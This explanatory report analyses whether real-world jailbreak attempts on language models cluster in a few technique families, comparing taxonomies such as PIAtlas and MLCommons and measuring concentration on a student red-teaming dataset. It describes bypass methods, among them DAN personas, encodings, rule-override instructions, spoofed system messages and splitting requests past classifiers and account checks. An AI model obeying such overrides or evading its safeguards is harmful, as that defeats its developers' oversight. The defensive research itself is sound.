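# Do real-world jailbreak attempts cluster in a few reusable technique families?

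## What a jailbreak attempt is and who keeps records of them

A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, meant to make a language model produce something that its safety training or other safeguards should prevent. Companies that run chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, forbid some uses, including help with weapons and malware. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) traces the word "jailbreak" to social media posts from 2022. It then spread through Reddit forums along with a popular prompt called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", which told ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules.

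DAN is consistent with the view that jailbreakers mostly copy a few reliable tricks from one another until the tricks stop working. Alternatively, most attackers may improvise, with the famous tricks making up only a small part of what they try. In statistical terms, the question is whether most attempts fall in the head of the distribution (the few most frequent techniques) or in its tail (the many rare ones). Answering it requires counting attempts, where an attempt is one try by one person against one model, whether or not it succeeds.

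Whether jailbreak attempts cluster matters to anyone defending a deployed model, because every countermeasure has drawbacks. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, so that it pointed out software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. If a few techniques account for most attempts, a handful of such filters could stop much of the problem. If they don't, a defender can keep adding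 filters, block more harmless requests, and still face mostly unfamiliar attacks. Even a rarely used technique can matter, though. The Amazon technique was a single finding by professional researchers, and its consequences did not depend on how many people were using it.

### How a model comes to refuse

A model trained only to predict text will go along with nearly any request, so developers train it further on dangerous requests paired with safe responses. They also train it on known jailbreaks so that it learns to refuse disguised requests as well as plain ones. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but it can still fail on inputs unlike those in the training data. A jailbreak aimed at this layer of defense changes how the request looks or adds a reason to comply, without changing what is requested.

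Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check what goes into and comes out of the model. An input classifier examines the prompt, and an output classifier examines the reply as the model generates it. Each misses some attacks when used alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from Anthropic's own test sessions. Some attackers got a request past the input classifier by scattering fragments of it through innocent-looking text. Others had the model answer in substitute words that meant nothing without the question. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in light of the prompt. To save computation, a classifier that needs less of it screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier.

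OpenAI runs a similar cascade and adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that when these classifiers detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the system pauses the reply until a separate check clears or blocks it. A jailbreak against such a system has to get the model to answer and keep the safeguards from recognizing the exchange as harmful. These aims often conflict, since Cunningham and colleagues found that heavy disguise makes the model's answers worse, though by very different amounts for different attacks.

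Account enforcement targets the user instead of the message. OpenAI tells developers that it may limit access while it reviews suspicious cybersecurity activity, and that it will sometimes flag legitimate research. It bans some users outright. Its model refuses more requests from accounts rated as higher risk and fewer from vetted security researchers, so the same prompt can fail on one account and succeed on another. Clever wording does little against a ban, but attackers can divide the work over several sessions or accounts so that each piece looks permissible. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes this tactic and the use of stolen accounts belonging to trusted users.

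*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) says the big laboratories have converged on this kind of layering because training alone is not enough. To interpret published test results, a reader has to know which layers were switched on. For instance, the jailbreak scores in the Astra card measure only one layer, the main model without its production classifiers.

### The parts of an attempt

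Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels. A user asks it to play a librarian who loves retelling plots to visitors, and then has a visitor ask who the murderer is. The visitor's question is the payload, the part of the attack that states the forbidden request. The librarian scene is the template, the text around the payload that the user can reuse for another novel by changing the title. The technique is the method behind the template, which here is giving the model a persona to whom the rule does not seem to apply.

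Another user might write a new scene about a talkative bookseller, which would be a new template for the same technique. A user who also asks for the murderer's name spelled backwards is combining a persona with an encoding. Combining several techniques in one attack is called composition. Techniques that work through the same mechanism form a technique family, though researchers disagree on the boundaries between families.

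As the example shows, two honest counts could disagree if one counts templates and the other counts techniques. A thousand people pasting the librarian scene would all be using one template, while a thousand people each inventing a storyteller would be using many, but the technique would be the same in every case.

A jailbreak's technique is also separate from its subject matter. Rao and colleagues distinguish technique from intent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, likewise separates the attack mechanism from the hazard, meaning the kind of harm the output could do. The same technique can be used for every hazard, and a set of prompts that all ask for malware may use a dozen different techniques.

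Some templates work for many different forbidden requests. These are called universal jailbreaks, and they worry defenders most. Anthropic contrasts them with narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and minor ones, which unlock only requests that the company blocks as a precaution. On the draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 episode, a jailbreak rates as more serious the more tasks it works on and the easier it is to obtain. Techniques that are already public get the top mark for ease.

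### What falls outside the definition

Many forbidden requests involve no technique, because the user simply asks. Maple and colleagues call the bare request a seed prompt and the same request wrapped in a technique an attack prompt, and they ran both on eight models whose weights anyone can download. The bare requests drew an unsafe answer 11.08% of the time and the wrapped ones 18.65%. On three of the larger models, however, the wrapped requests drew fewer unsafe answers than the bare ones, perhaps because those models reacted to the signs of a jailbreak or failed to understand the transformed text. A harmful reply is therefore poor evidence that anyone used a technique, which is a problem for research on chat logs. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for finding jailbreaks in large collections of conversations, and its users start by filtering for malicious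 content in the replies. This filter lets in plain requests that worked and drops jailbreaks that failed.

Using a model that lacks the safeguard in question is also not a jailbreak. Anthropic sells Mythos 5, a version of the model underlying Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A partner who asks Mythos 5 for an exploit and gets one has not bypassed a safeguard. The same is true of someone who runs a downloaded model after removing its refusal training. These uses may do as much harm as a jailbreak, but they involve no jailbreak attempt to count, and people with access to such a model have little reason to learn jailbreaking.

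Prompt injection is harder to separate from jailbreaking. The term covers attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Rao and colleagues, writing when many people treated the two terms as synonyms, give the example of a user who asks for Hindi from an application told to translate English into Spanish. If the model produces Hindi, they call it jailbroken. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, propose defining a jailbreak by its goal, defeating the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, exploiting the model's failure to tell trusted instructions from untrusted text. Under these definitions, the Hindi request is an injection but not a jailbreak, because developers don't train models to refuse Hindi. The two categories overlap heavily. For example, a user who tells a customer-service bot to ignore its instructions and explain how to make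 a weapon is doing both.

The attacker's position often differs too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that the jailbreaker is typically the user, who controls the input directly, whereas an indirect injection is placed in a web page or e-mail that somebody else's AI agent will read. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes the two as successive steps, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the model's context and a jailbreak then gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Much of the best data on attack techniques comes from injection contests, which provide evidence about jailbreaks only to the extent that the same constructions, such as personas, are used for both.

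The people involved sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded. The hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently discussing explosives and other sensitive subjects, along with what was allegedly its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. In the company's view, a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Pliny's efforts to get the forbidden material count as attempts either way, so the disagreement matters only when counting successes.

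### Five kinds of record

Nobody outside the companies sees jailbreak attempts as they arrive. Researchers work from five kinds of record, and each has gaps of its own.

Users post jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord and dedicated sites, and researchers collect them. One collection that Jin and colleagues used holds 666 prompts. Few people post failed attempts. Some successful prompts are also missing from these collections, because a prompt tends to stop working once the provider has seen it, which gives users a reason to hide it. Jin and colleagues note that malicious users often keep their prompts private. Unless researchers have some measure of use, they also can't tell how many people went on to use a posted prompt.

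Public chat logs come closer to what people actually type. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations and WildChat has more than half a million, both collected from people using chatbots on open research platforms. They include failed and half-hearted attempts as well as successful ones. They leave out users of ordinary commercial services, who may behave differently. Jin and colleagues say that the anonymity of the public platforms typically leads to a higher rate of jailbreak attempts. The logs presumably also miss serious criminals, who have reason to avoid a site that publishes conversations.

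Some records come from competitions in which organisers set a goal and invite people to break a defended model. The better archives keep every entry. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions in two such contests achieved their objective, so an archive of winning entries would have omitted nearly everything the contestants tried. Contests lack variety of purpose because the organisers choose the payload, and entrants don't risk being banned. Companies that run their own contests may release only the totals. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported about 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public bug bounty for Fable 5, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The attempts included two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, but these totals don't show which techniques the other entrants tried.

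Incident and threat reports are the main source of information about criminals and state-linked groups. AI companies and security firms write these reports about cases they have caught, so the reports leave out attackers who went unnoticed and cases the writer chose not to publish. They rarely include the actual prompts, although logs from the security group Cisco Talos are an exception. Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that attackers may use different models at different stages.

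Research papers describe techniques that researchers invented, automated or collected. Academic publishing favours novelty, so the papers leave out most of the repetition that would show which techniques are popular, and they include methods that perhaps no one has tried outside a laboratory. Frequencies taken from this literature therefore need careful interpretation. The classification that Maple and colleagues use gives a prevalence figure for each mechanism, but the figure measures how often the mechanism appears in the material used to build the classification, not how often people try it on a live model.

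The providers hold by far the most complete records of jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's monitoring system scans messages in all conversations for biological and cybersecurity risks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic keeps business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days to manage malicious activity. These records are still incomplete because some customers have agreements under which the provider retains nothing.

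Little of this material reaches the public, partly out of commercial caution and partly because the conversations are private. Maple and colleagues, who withhold their own prompts and templates, argue that releasing them would make misuse easier and would let developers train models to pass the test without making them safer. OpenAI's public summary of its safeguards likewise leaves out details that attackers could use. OpenAI does publish scores on test sets built from real user conversations, but it chose those conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

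## What counts as one technique and what counts as a family

The number of techniques in a collection of attacks depends on the rule for grouping them. In October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections, and used it to label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public test suites. PIAtlas divides attacks into classes, which are technique families, and each class into techniques. The total for these templates depends heavily on whether one counts classes or techniques.

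| What counts as different | Number found |
|---|---|
| The text of the template | 4,663 |
| The combination of techniques | 631 |
| The combination of classes | 41 |
| The technique | 33 |
| The class | 6 |

Every template is a new attack under the first count, while the last count gives only six kinds. Both counts are correct, so a claim that attackers reuse "a few techniques" can't be tested until somebody specifies which count it uses.

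### Wording, meaning and mechanism

The simplest rule treats two prompts as the same if their text matches. Damianakis and Psounis started from 868,374 records in twenty public datasets, and deleting exact duplicates removed nearly half of them. One group of datasets shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions. Exact matching reliably finds copies but misses near-copies, since one extra space makes a prompt count as new. Removing the payload and comparing only the templates helps somewhat. Even then, 2,000 of the 4,663 templates come from one test suite whose makers combined five wrappers with 400 tool names, and a human reader would probably count those 2,000 as five attacks.

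A looser rule groups prompts by meaning. An encoder program converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and a second program sorts the lists into clusters. But a prompt's meaning includes its subject. An encoder may group two malware requests although one uses a persona and the other a cipher, and separate two persona prompts because one concerns malware and the other fraud. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing how each attack works and grouping the descriptions. Dziemian and colleagues did something similar in 2026, when they derived 27 strategies from contest entries that a language model had tagged. The groups then depend on the words the describer chooses. For the librarian scene in the detective-novel example, one person may write "role play" and another "fiction".

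Most jailbreak taxonomies aim to group attacks by mechanism, meaning how the attack gets the model to comply, regardless of its subject or wording. This is what "family" usually means. But in most cases nobody can yet observe the mechanism. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanisms behind jailbreaks as poorly understood. Zhou, Sun and Meng object that existing taxonomies sort attacks by the method of manipulation rather than the underlying mechanism. In practice, a coder looks at how someone built the prompt and infers why it works, so two techniques in the same family may exploit quite different weaknesses in the model.

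### Four ways of drawing the families

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an influential early paper, traces jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. In the first, competing objectives, the attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example by demanding that every reply open with an enthusiastic yes. In the second, mismatched generalization, the attacker uses an ability that safety training didn't cover well, such as reading Base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits. A model learns to read Base64 from its general training data, but its safety training may contain few harmful requests in that form. Most of the 30 methods tested in the paper were built from these two ideas. The division explains why safeguards fail, but two categories are too few to show much about which techniques are popular.

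Liu, Deng and colleagues, also in 2023, sorted jailbreak prompts by visible pattern in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. They found ten patterns of three types:

- Pretending changes the context of the conversation. It covers playing a character, assuming a responsibility and taking part in a research experiment.
- Attention shifting gives the model a different task, such as continuing a text, reasoning through a problem, running a program or translating.
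- Privilege escalation invokes a special authority or mode, such as a superior model, an administrator mode or a simulated jailbroken model.

These patterns are easy to recognize, but some have unclear boundaries. When Damianakis and Psounis tried to place them in PIAtlas, they could find only a closest match for the "superior model" pattern because its definition was too vague.

Rao and colleagues arranged techniques by linguistic level. The lowest level covers unusual spellings and encodings. The higher levels are vocabulary, grammar, meaning and finally pragmatics, the use of language in context. The pragmatic level includes role play, persuasion and simply repeating an instruction. PIAtlas divides the techniques at this level among four classes, so a finding that "pragmatic" attacks dominate would not show which techniques the attackers used.

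The industry consortium MLCommons designed its scheme for auditors, who need to know exactly what a safety test covered. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that overlapping categories make annotators disagree and comparisons unstable. They therefore require every prompt to go into exactly one of the lowest-level categories, which they call leaves. The scheme has four families:

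- perturbation, which makes small changes to the text while keeping its meaning
- encoding abuse, which includes wrapping a request in a data format as well as encoding it
- overt carriers, such as open orders to drop the rules, personas and innocent pretexts
- composition and ordering, which nests a request inside something else or splits and rearranges it

The families contain eight categories and seventeen leaf mechanisms. In the benchmark that followed, Maple and colleagues assign each attack to a leaf by its dominant mechanism. The shares of the leaves therefore add up to 100%, which makes concentration easy to calculate, but a prompt that combines a persona with an encoding counts as only one of them. The scheme also leaves out multi-turn attacks and those that rely mainly on social engineering, so it could classify few of the attempts in a dataset made up mostly of either.

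Other recent schemes have different numbers of families. *Jailbreak Foundry*, a project that reproduced 30 published attacks, distinguishes five kinds of mechanism, including one reserved for attacks that combine several disguises. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families.

### PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis started from the model rather than from a list of known attacks. They asked what else in the text an attacker with a fixed request could change to make the model comply. They describe the handling of an instruction as six decisions: the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses a form of response. This is a simplified description of behaviour, and they don't claim that the model's architecture contains six such steps.

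Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and an attacker can change any one part without changing the others. That gives six classes. The table illustrates them with a user who wants a model trained not to reveal endings to name the murderer in a detective novel.

| Class | Part that changes | Example | Techniques in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The user tells the model to disregard its earlier rules | 7 |
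| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The user formats the question to look like a system message | 5 |
| Obfuscation | Legibility | The user writes the question backwards | 8 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The user claims to be the novel's publisher | 7 |
| Scenario framing | The situation | The user asks the model to play a talkative librarian | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | The user forbids the model to decline | 3 |

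Within each class, a single criterion separates the techniques. Scenario framing techniques, for instance, differ in which part of the situation the attacker replaces: who the model is (a persona), what system it runs as (a simulation), what world it is in (fiction and hypotheticals), or what activity it is doing (a game). The six classes contain 34 techniques, one of which does not occur in the 4,663 templates. The techniques divide into 131 sub-techniques, the recognizable forms they take in real text. Sub-techniques of the persona technique include an unrestricted AI, a villain and a split personality.

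A construction counts as a technique if it is visible in the text, changes the part its class covers without altering the request, acts on the model and not merely on a human reader or a separate detector, and is not already covered by another technique in its class. A sub-technique needs only one public source that documents it. The attacker's goal, the route by which the text arrives, and the method of finding the construction do not affect the classification, so an instruction hidden in an e-mail and the same instruction typed into a chat window count as the same construction.

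Adding a seventh class is much harder than adding a technique. A candidate must meet all of these conditions:

- It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
- Nobody can express it as a technique of an existing class without changing that mechanism.
- It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
- A distinct kind of defence targets it.

Two classes merge if models process both parts of the text in one decision, or if every technique in one class fits into the other unchanged. The authors describe their count of six classes as heuristic. They concede that merging social engineering with scenario framing would make sense, although it would hide the difference between giving the model a reason and changing its situation.

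Labels apply to stretches of text rather than whole attacks, so one prompt can receive several classes. Short rules cover the recurring borderline cases. In the detective example, a question written backwards is obfuscation, but a plainly worded request to spell the murderer's name backwards is output coercion, because it changes the answer rather than the question. A coder relying on the everyday word "encoding" would group the two together.

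Claude Opus 5.5 applied these rules to the 4,663 templates and another 4,000 from an e-mail injection contest. To check how consistently the rules work, Damianakis labelled 300 of these records by hand without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels had a micro-F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. This measure penalizes both wrong and missing labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. The complete set of classes matched for 87.3% of the records, but the complete set of techniques matched for only 56%, so some of the 631 combinations in the first table are probably labelling noise. Damianakis was the only human annotator and had helped to design the scheme. The scores therefore show that a language model can apply the rules much as their author does, but not whether two independent coders would agree as closely.

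### One persona prompt under three schemes

A DAN-style prompt might tell the model to play an AI that has broken free of its developer, declare the developer's rules void, and require each reply to open with the character's name.

Rao and colleagues would call this cognitive hacking, a pragmatic technique that also includes imagined "safe" scenarios. Under the MLCommons scheme it goes to a leaf for DAN-style composites. That leaf belongs to the category of direct overrides, while ordinary persona prompts have a leaf of their own in a different category. PIAtlas gives the prompt three classes: scenario framing for the persona, instruction manipulation for the cancelled rules and output coercion for the compulsory opening. (Strictly speaking, PIAtlas covers this prompt only where it is also an injection.)

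Suppose a thousand people paste this prompt into a chatbot. A researcher using PIAtlas would report a thousand uses of a persona, a thousand overrides and a thousand forced openings. A researcher using the MLCommons leaves would report a thousand DAN-style composites and no persona role play. Both would find strong concentration, because everyone used the same template, but they would disagree about whether role play was popular. Percentages from studies with different schemes can be compared only after someone has recoded the prompts.

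### Are a few families inevitable?

A finding that a few families account for most attacks may partly reflect how broad the families are. If every attack belongs to one of *k* categories, the *m* largest categories must together hold at least *m*/*k* of the attacks. The three largest of six families therefore hold at least half, even when attacks are spread evenly, while the three largest of the seventeen MLCommons leaves could hold as little as about 18%. A scheme can also produce concentration by ignoring the differences of interest. In a 2026 survey of injection attacks, Wang and colleagues sorted attacks by how the attacker generates the payload and put most handwritten ones under "manual template", which would make human attackers appear to have hardly more than one technique.

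PIAtlas is open to the same objection, and the main check on its six classes doesn't remove it. Damianakis and Psounis collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes and tried to fit each into the classes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class. The other 709 described something other than construction, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery route, and none required a seventh class. This is good evidence that the classes cover the published vocabulary, but broad classes cover things easily, and one of these is a deliberate catch-all. PIAtlas labels any text that passes no other test as instruction manipulation, because every injection contains an instruction. Damianakis and Psounis also drew on the published literature to design the classes, and did the matching themselves.

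The same comparison gives clearer evidence of how much the schemes miss. Only eight of the 29 schemes compared in most detail have a category for structural spoofing. A researcher using one of the others could study a dataset full of fake system messages and never report them as a family.

A better answer to the sceptic would be to find the families without using the labels. Damianakis and Psounis tried this on the 4,663 templates. They removed the payloads, instructed an encoder to represent each text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic, and used a standard algorithm to sort the results into 33 clusters. They then measured how well the clusters matched the 631 combinations of techniques, using adjusted mutual information, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clusters scored 0.51. The same encoder scored 0.36 without the instruction about strategy,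 and grouping the templates by the test suite they came from scored 0.40.

The labels therefore correspond to something in the text that a program can partly detect without having seen the labels. But without the suite that contributed 2,000 near-identical templates, the score falls to 0.37, against 0.32 for grouping by source. The number of clusters was also set at 33 to match the number of techniques in the labels. Another algorithm, which chose the number itself, found two, four or sixteen clusters depending on the encoder, and in one case set aside 81% of the templates as noise. These results don't show that attacks naturally fall into six groups.

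The clusters also still depended on wording. Within one test suite, two templates with the same combination of techniques shared a cluster 48% of the time, compared with 9% for templates with different combinations. Across suites, having the same combination made practically no difference, and templates that did shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time, less often than random pairs. The same would probably happen when users on different forums write up the same trick in their own style. A study that relied on clustering alone would then overstate the number of techniques and the length of the tail.

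### What would make the claim informative

The arithmetic objection is much weaker if the shares are very uneven within a scheme that the researcher fixed before counting. If three of six families held 95% of attempts, that would be a real finding, because an even spread would put only 50% in any three. The finding would be stronger if a few of the 34 techniques also accounted for most attempts, or if the attempts looked concentrated under both PIAtlas and the MLCommons leaves. In PIAtlas, instruction manipulation needs to be treated separately because it occurs in nearly every record, so any set of top classes that includes it covers almost all records.

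It would also help to know how fast new categories appear as the data grow. The second ten thousand attempts should add few categories to the first ten thousand if attackers mostly reuse techniques, and many if they mostly improvise. The PIAtlas labels can't settle this because the labelling model was limited to a closed list of 34 techniques. The number of combinations can still grow under a closed list, and the 631 found in 4,663 templates show that a small set of techniques can produce a great variety of attacks. A proper test needs a "none of these" label and coders who are willing to use it.

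The most demanding test of a taxonomy is whether later attacks fit its existing categories. Taxonomies have failed this test before. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff et al., 2023) listed 29 prompt-hacking techniques but had no class for social engineering. A year later, Zeng and colleagues published jailbreaks built on 40 persuasion techniques from social science, which would have required adding a new class to the 2023 list.

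PIAtlas has not yet been tested this way. Damianakis and Psounis show that several attacks often proposed as new kinds fit their classes. For example, they treat the gradual escalation of requests over a conversation as social engineering through commitment. They treat filling the prompt with invented exchanges, in which the model complies, as structural spoofing. But both attacks were public before they drew up the classes. The MLCommons benchmark isn't such a test either. Maple and colleagues used the earlier taxonomy unchanged, but they picked known attacks to represent each of its categories.

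A fair test would apply the October 2026 version of PIAtlas, unchanged, to attacks that appear later. Any attack fits the instruction manipulation label, so even one that used an unfamiliar mechanism would get a label. The sign of a new mechanism would more likely be a growing number of successful attacks that have only that label and whose success a plain command cannot explain.

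## How to measure whether attempts are concentrated

After a researcher sorts the attempts into a fixed list of families, each family's share is its count divided by the total number of attempts. Economists use shares like these to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, and ecologists use them to judge whether a few species dominate a forest. Their measures work for jailbreaks too. Let *p*₁ be the share of the most common family, *p*₂ the share of the second most common, and so on.

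### Four measures

The top-*k* share adds up the shares of the *k* most common families:

*C*ₖ = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ

The share of attempts in the *k* largest families is easy to understand, but someone has to choose *k*, and the share doesn't show how attempts are divided among those families. The top-two share is 60% whether the two largest families have 30% each or one has 59% and the other 1%.

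The Herfindahl index avoids both problems by adding up the squared shares of all the families:

*H* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

The index *H* equals the probability that two attempts picked at random belong to the same family. It is 1 if all attempts belong to one family, and 1/*K* if *K* families are equally common. Its inverse, *N* = 1/*H*, is easier to interpret and is called the effective number of families, because *N* equally common families would give the same *H*. If two families split the attempts evenly, *N* is 2. If they split them 90 to 10, *H* is 0.82 and *N* is only about 1.2.

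A third approach is to rank techniques from most to least frequent and see how quickly the frequencies fall. In many kinds of data, including the words in a novel and the populations of cities, they fall roughly as a power of the rank. The frequency of the technique at rank *r* is then proportional to 1/*r*ᵃ (notation slightly simplified from *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, 2024). On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and *a* is its steepness. When *a* is 0, all techniques are equally common. When *a* is 1, the second is half as common as the first and the third is a third as common, a pattern known as Zipf's law. With 1,000 techniques, the top ten would account for 39% of attempts if *a* were 1 and 94% if *a* were 2.

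Ordinary regression is a poor way to find the slope. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, generated a million numbers from a power law with an exponent of exactly 2.5, and a straight-line fit to their histogram gave 2.26. A formula that uses the raw values recovered 2.500:

*g* = 1 + *n* / [ln(*x*₁/*x*ₘᵢₙ) + … + ln(*x*ₙ/*x*ₘᵢₙ)]

Here the *x* values would be the numbers of times each technique occurs, and *x*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest count at which the power law holds. The exponent *g* describes how many techniques have each frequency. It is related to the slope of the ranked curve by *a* = 1/(*g* − 1), so an error as large as the one in Newman's example would turn a slope of 0.67 into 0.79. A close straight-line fit is also weak evidence of a power law, because a straight line can account for most of the variance in data that follow some other distribution (*Power-law distributions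 in empirical data*, 2007).

These three measures describe only the techniques in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate concerns the ones that haven't turned up yet. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War. If *f*₁ techniques occur exactly once among *n* attempts, the estimated share of all attempts that use techniques not yet seen is:

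*U* = *f*₁ / *n*

The reason is that if you remove one attempt from the sample at random, the remaining attempts will lack its technique only if that technique occurred once, which has probability *f*₁/*n*. One more attempt should bring a new technique roughly that often. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*, which implies a typical error of at most about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 attempts.

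That guarantee holds for independent draws from an unchanging population, but jailbreakers copy one another and learn from failure. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a similar problem in fuzzing, a form of security testing in which one program feeds another millions of generated inputs. Good fuzzers build on each discovery, so the odds of finding something new change during the test. Ten minutes into one run, a forecast using related methods was that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's code within five more minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Similarly, a low Good-Turing estimate for this month's jailbreaks can't rule out a burst of new techniques next month after somebody posts a good idea.

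### A worked example from Rome

*Guarding the Guardrails* provides enough detail to try these measures out. Francesco Giarrusso and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from eliciting ethnic bias or harmful instructions to extracting a secret word from the system prompt. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand, giving a dialogue several labels if it combined several techniques.

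Attempts in the goal conflict family give the model competing instructions, for example by telling it to forget its rules or never to refuse. Cognitive overload attempts distract the model with side tasks or split a request into pieces. Data poisoning here means manipulating the model during the conversation through gradual escalation, false premises or invented examples, and does not involve training data.

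| Family | Dialogues | Share of labels | Successes | Share of labels on successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 30.3% | 105 | 33.8% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 27.2% | 74 | 23.8% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 12.6% | 38 | 12.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 10.9% | 36 | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 8.6% | 34 | 10.9% | 17.2% |
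| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 6.1% | 13 | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 4.4% | 11 | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| All labels | 2,296 | 100% | 311 | 100% | |

Two categories of dialogue fall outside the seven families. In 110 dialogues the student used no technique, and 7 succeeded (6.4%). Another 51 relied mainly on trigger strings that earlier researchers had found by automated search, and 12 succeeded (23.5%).

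The two largest families hold 1,320 of the 2,296 labels, or 57%. The Herfindahl index is:

*H* = (696² + 624² + 289² + 250² + 198² + 139² + 100²) / 2,296² = 0.206

The effective number of families is therefore 1/0.206, or about 4.8. The result is slightly different for successes, or if the two extra categories are counted as families.

| What is counted | Top family | Top two | *H* | Effective number |
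|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on all dialogues | 30.3% | 57.5% | 0.206 | 4.8 |
| Labels on successful dialogues | 33.8% | 57.6% | 0.214 | 4.7 |
| Labels on all dialogues, with the two extra categories | 28.3% | 53.7% | 0.183 | 5.5 |
| Seven equally common families, for comparison | 14.3% | 28.6% | 0.143 | 7.0 |

The students clearly favoured some families, since the top two hold twice the share of attempts that an even spread would give them. Still, an effective number of nearly five families out of seven is only moderate concentration. Counting successes instead of attempts barely changes the result because the families' success rates are fairly similar. A family's share of successes is proportional to its share of attempts multiplied by its success rate, so the two distributions can differ much only if some families succeed far more often than others.

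The other two measures are less useful here. Seven points are too few to establish a power law. A regression line through the seven ranked counts explains 92% of the variance and has a slope of 1.01, close to the 1 that Zipf's law predicts, but the second family is 90% as common as the first, when under Zipf's law it would be half as common. The Good-Turing estimate for unseen families is zero, since even the rarest family occurs 100 times. That result was almost certain, because the researchers had refined their taxonomy on the same dialogues and labelled them from a closed list.

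The success rates also call for caution. The project page for *Guarding the Guardrails* gives somewhat larger counts, with 1,398 conversations and 195 successes. On that page, persuasion has the highest success rate of the seven families, at 17.1%, just ahead of data poisoning at 16.9%. Encoding is last in both versions, but the order of the others is uncertain. Many of the successes were also not jailbreaks in the strict sense. When Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 as an attack detector, they excluded tasks such as revealing the secret word, and only 91 of the 185 successes remained. The excluded tasks involve breaking rules in the system prompt, which is closer to prompt injection.

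### When one attack has several labels

Impersonation appears in 51% of the dialogues but accounts for only 30% of the labels, because the average dialogue in the seven families has about 1.9 labels. Even if every one of those dialogues had used impersonation, with the total number of labels unchanged, its share of the labels would have been only about 52%. Multiple labels therefore limit how high measured concentration can be, so a Herfindahl index calculated from them isn't comparable with one from a scheme that allows a single label per attack.

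A defender may care more about how many attacks involve at least one of the top families. The totals in the table aren't enough to work this out, because they don't show how often the two largest families occur together. If every goal-conflict dialogue also used impersonation, the two families would cover 51% of all dialogues. They would cover about 88% if they overlapped as little as possible, assuming that the dialogues in the two extra categories have no family label. Finding the real figure would require the labelled dialogues, which the researchers have released.

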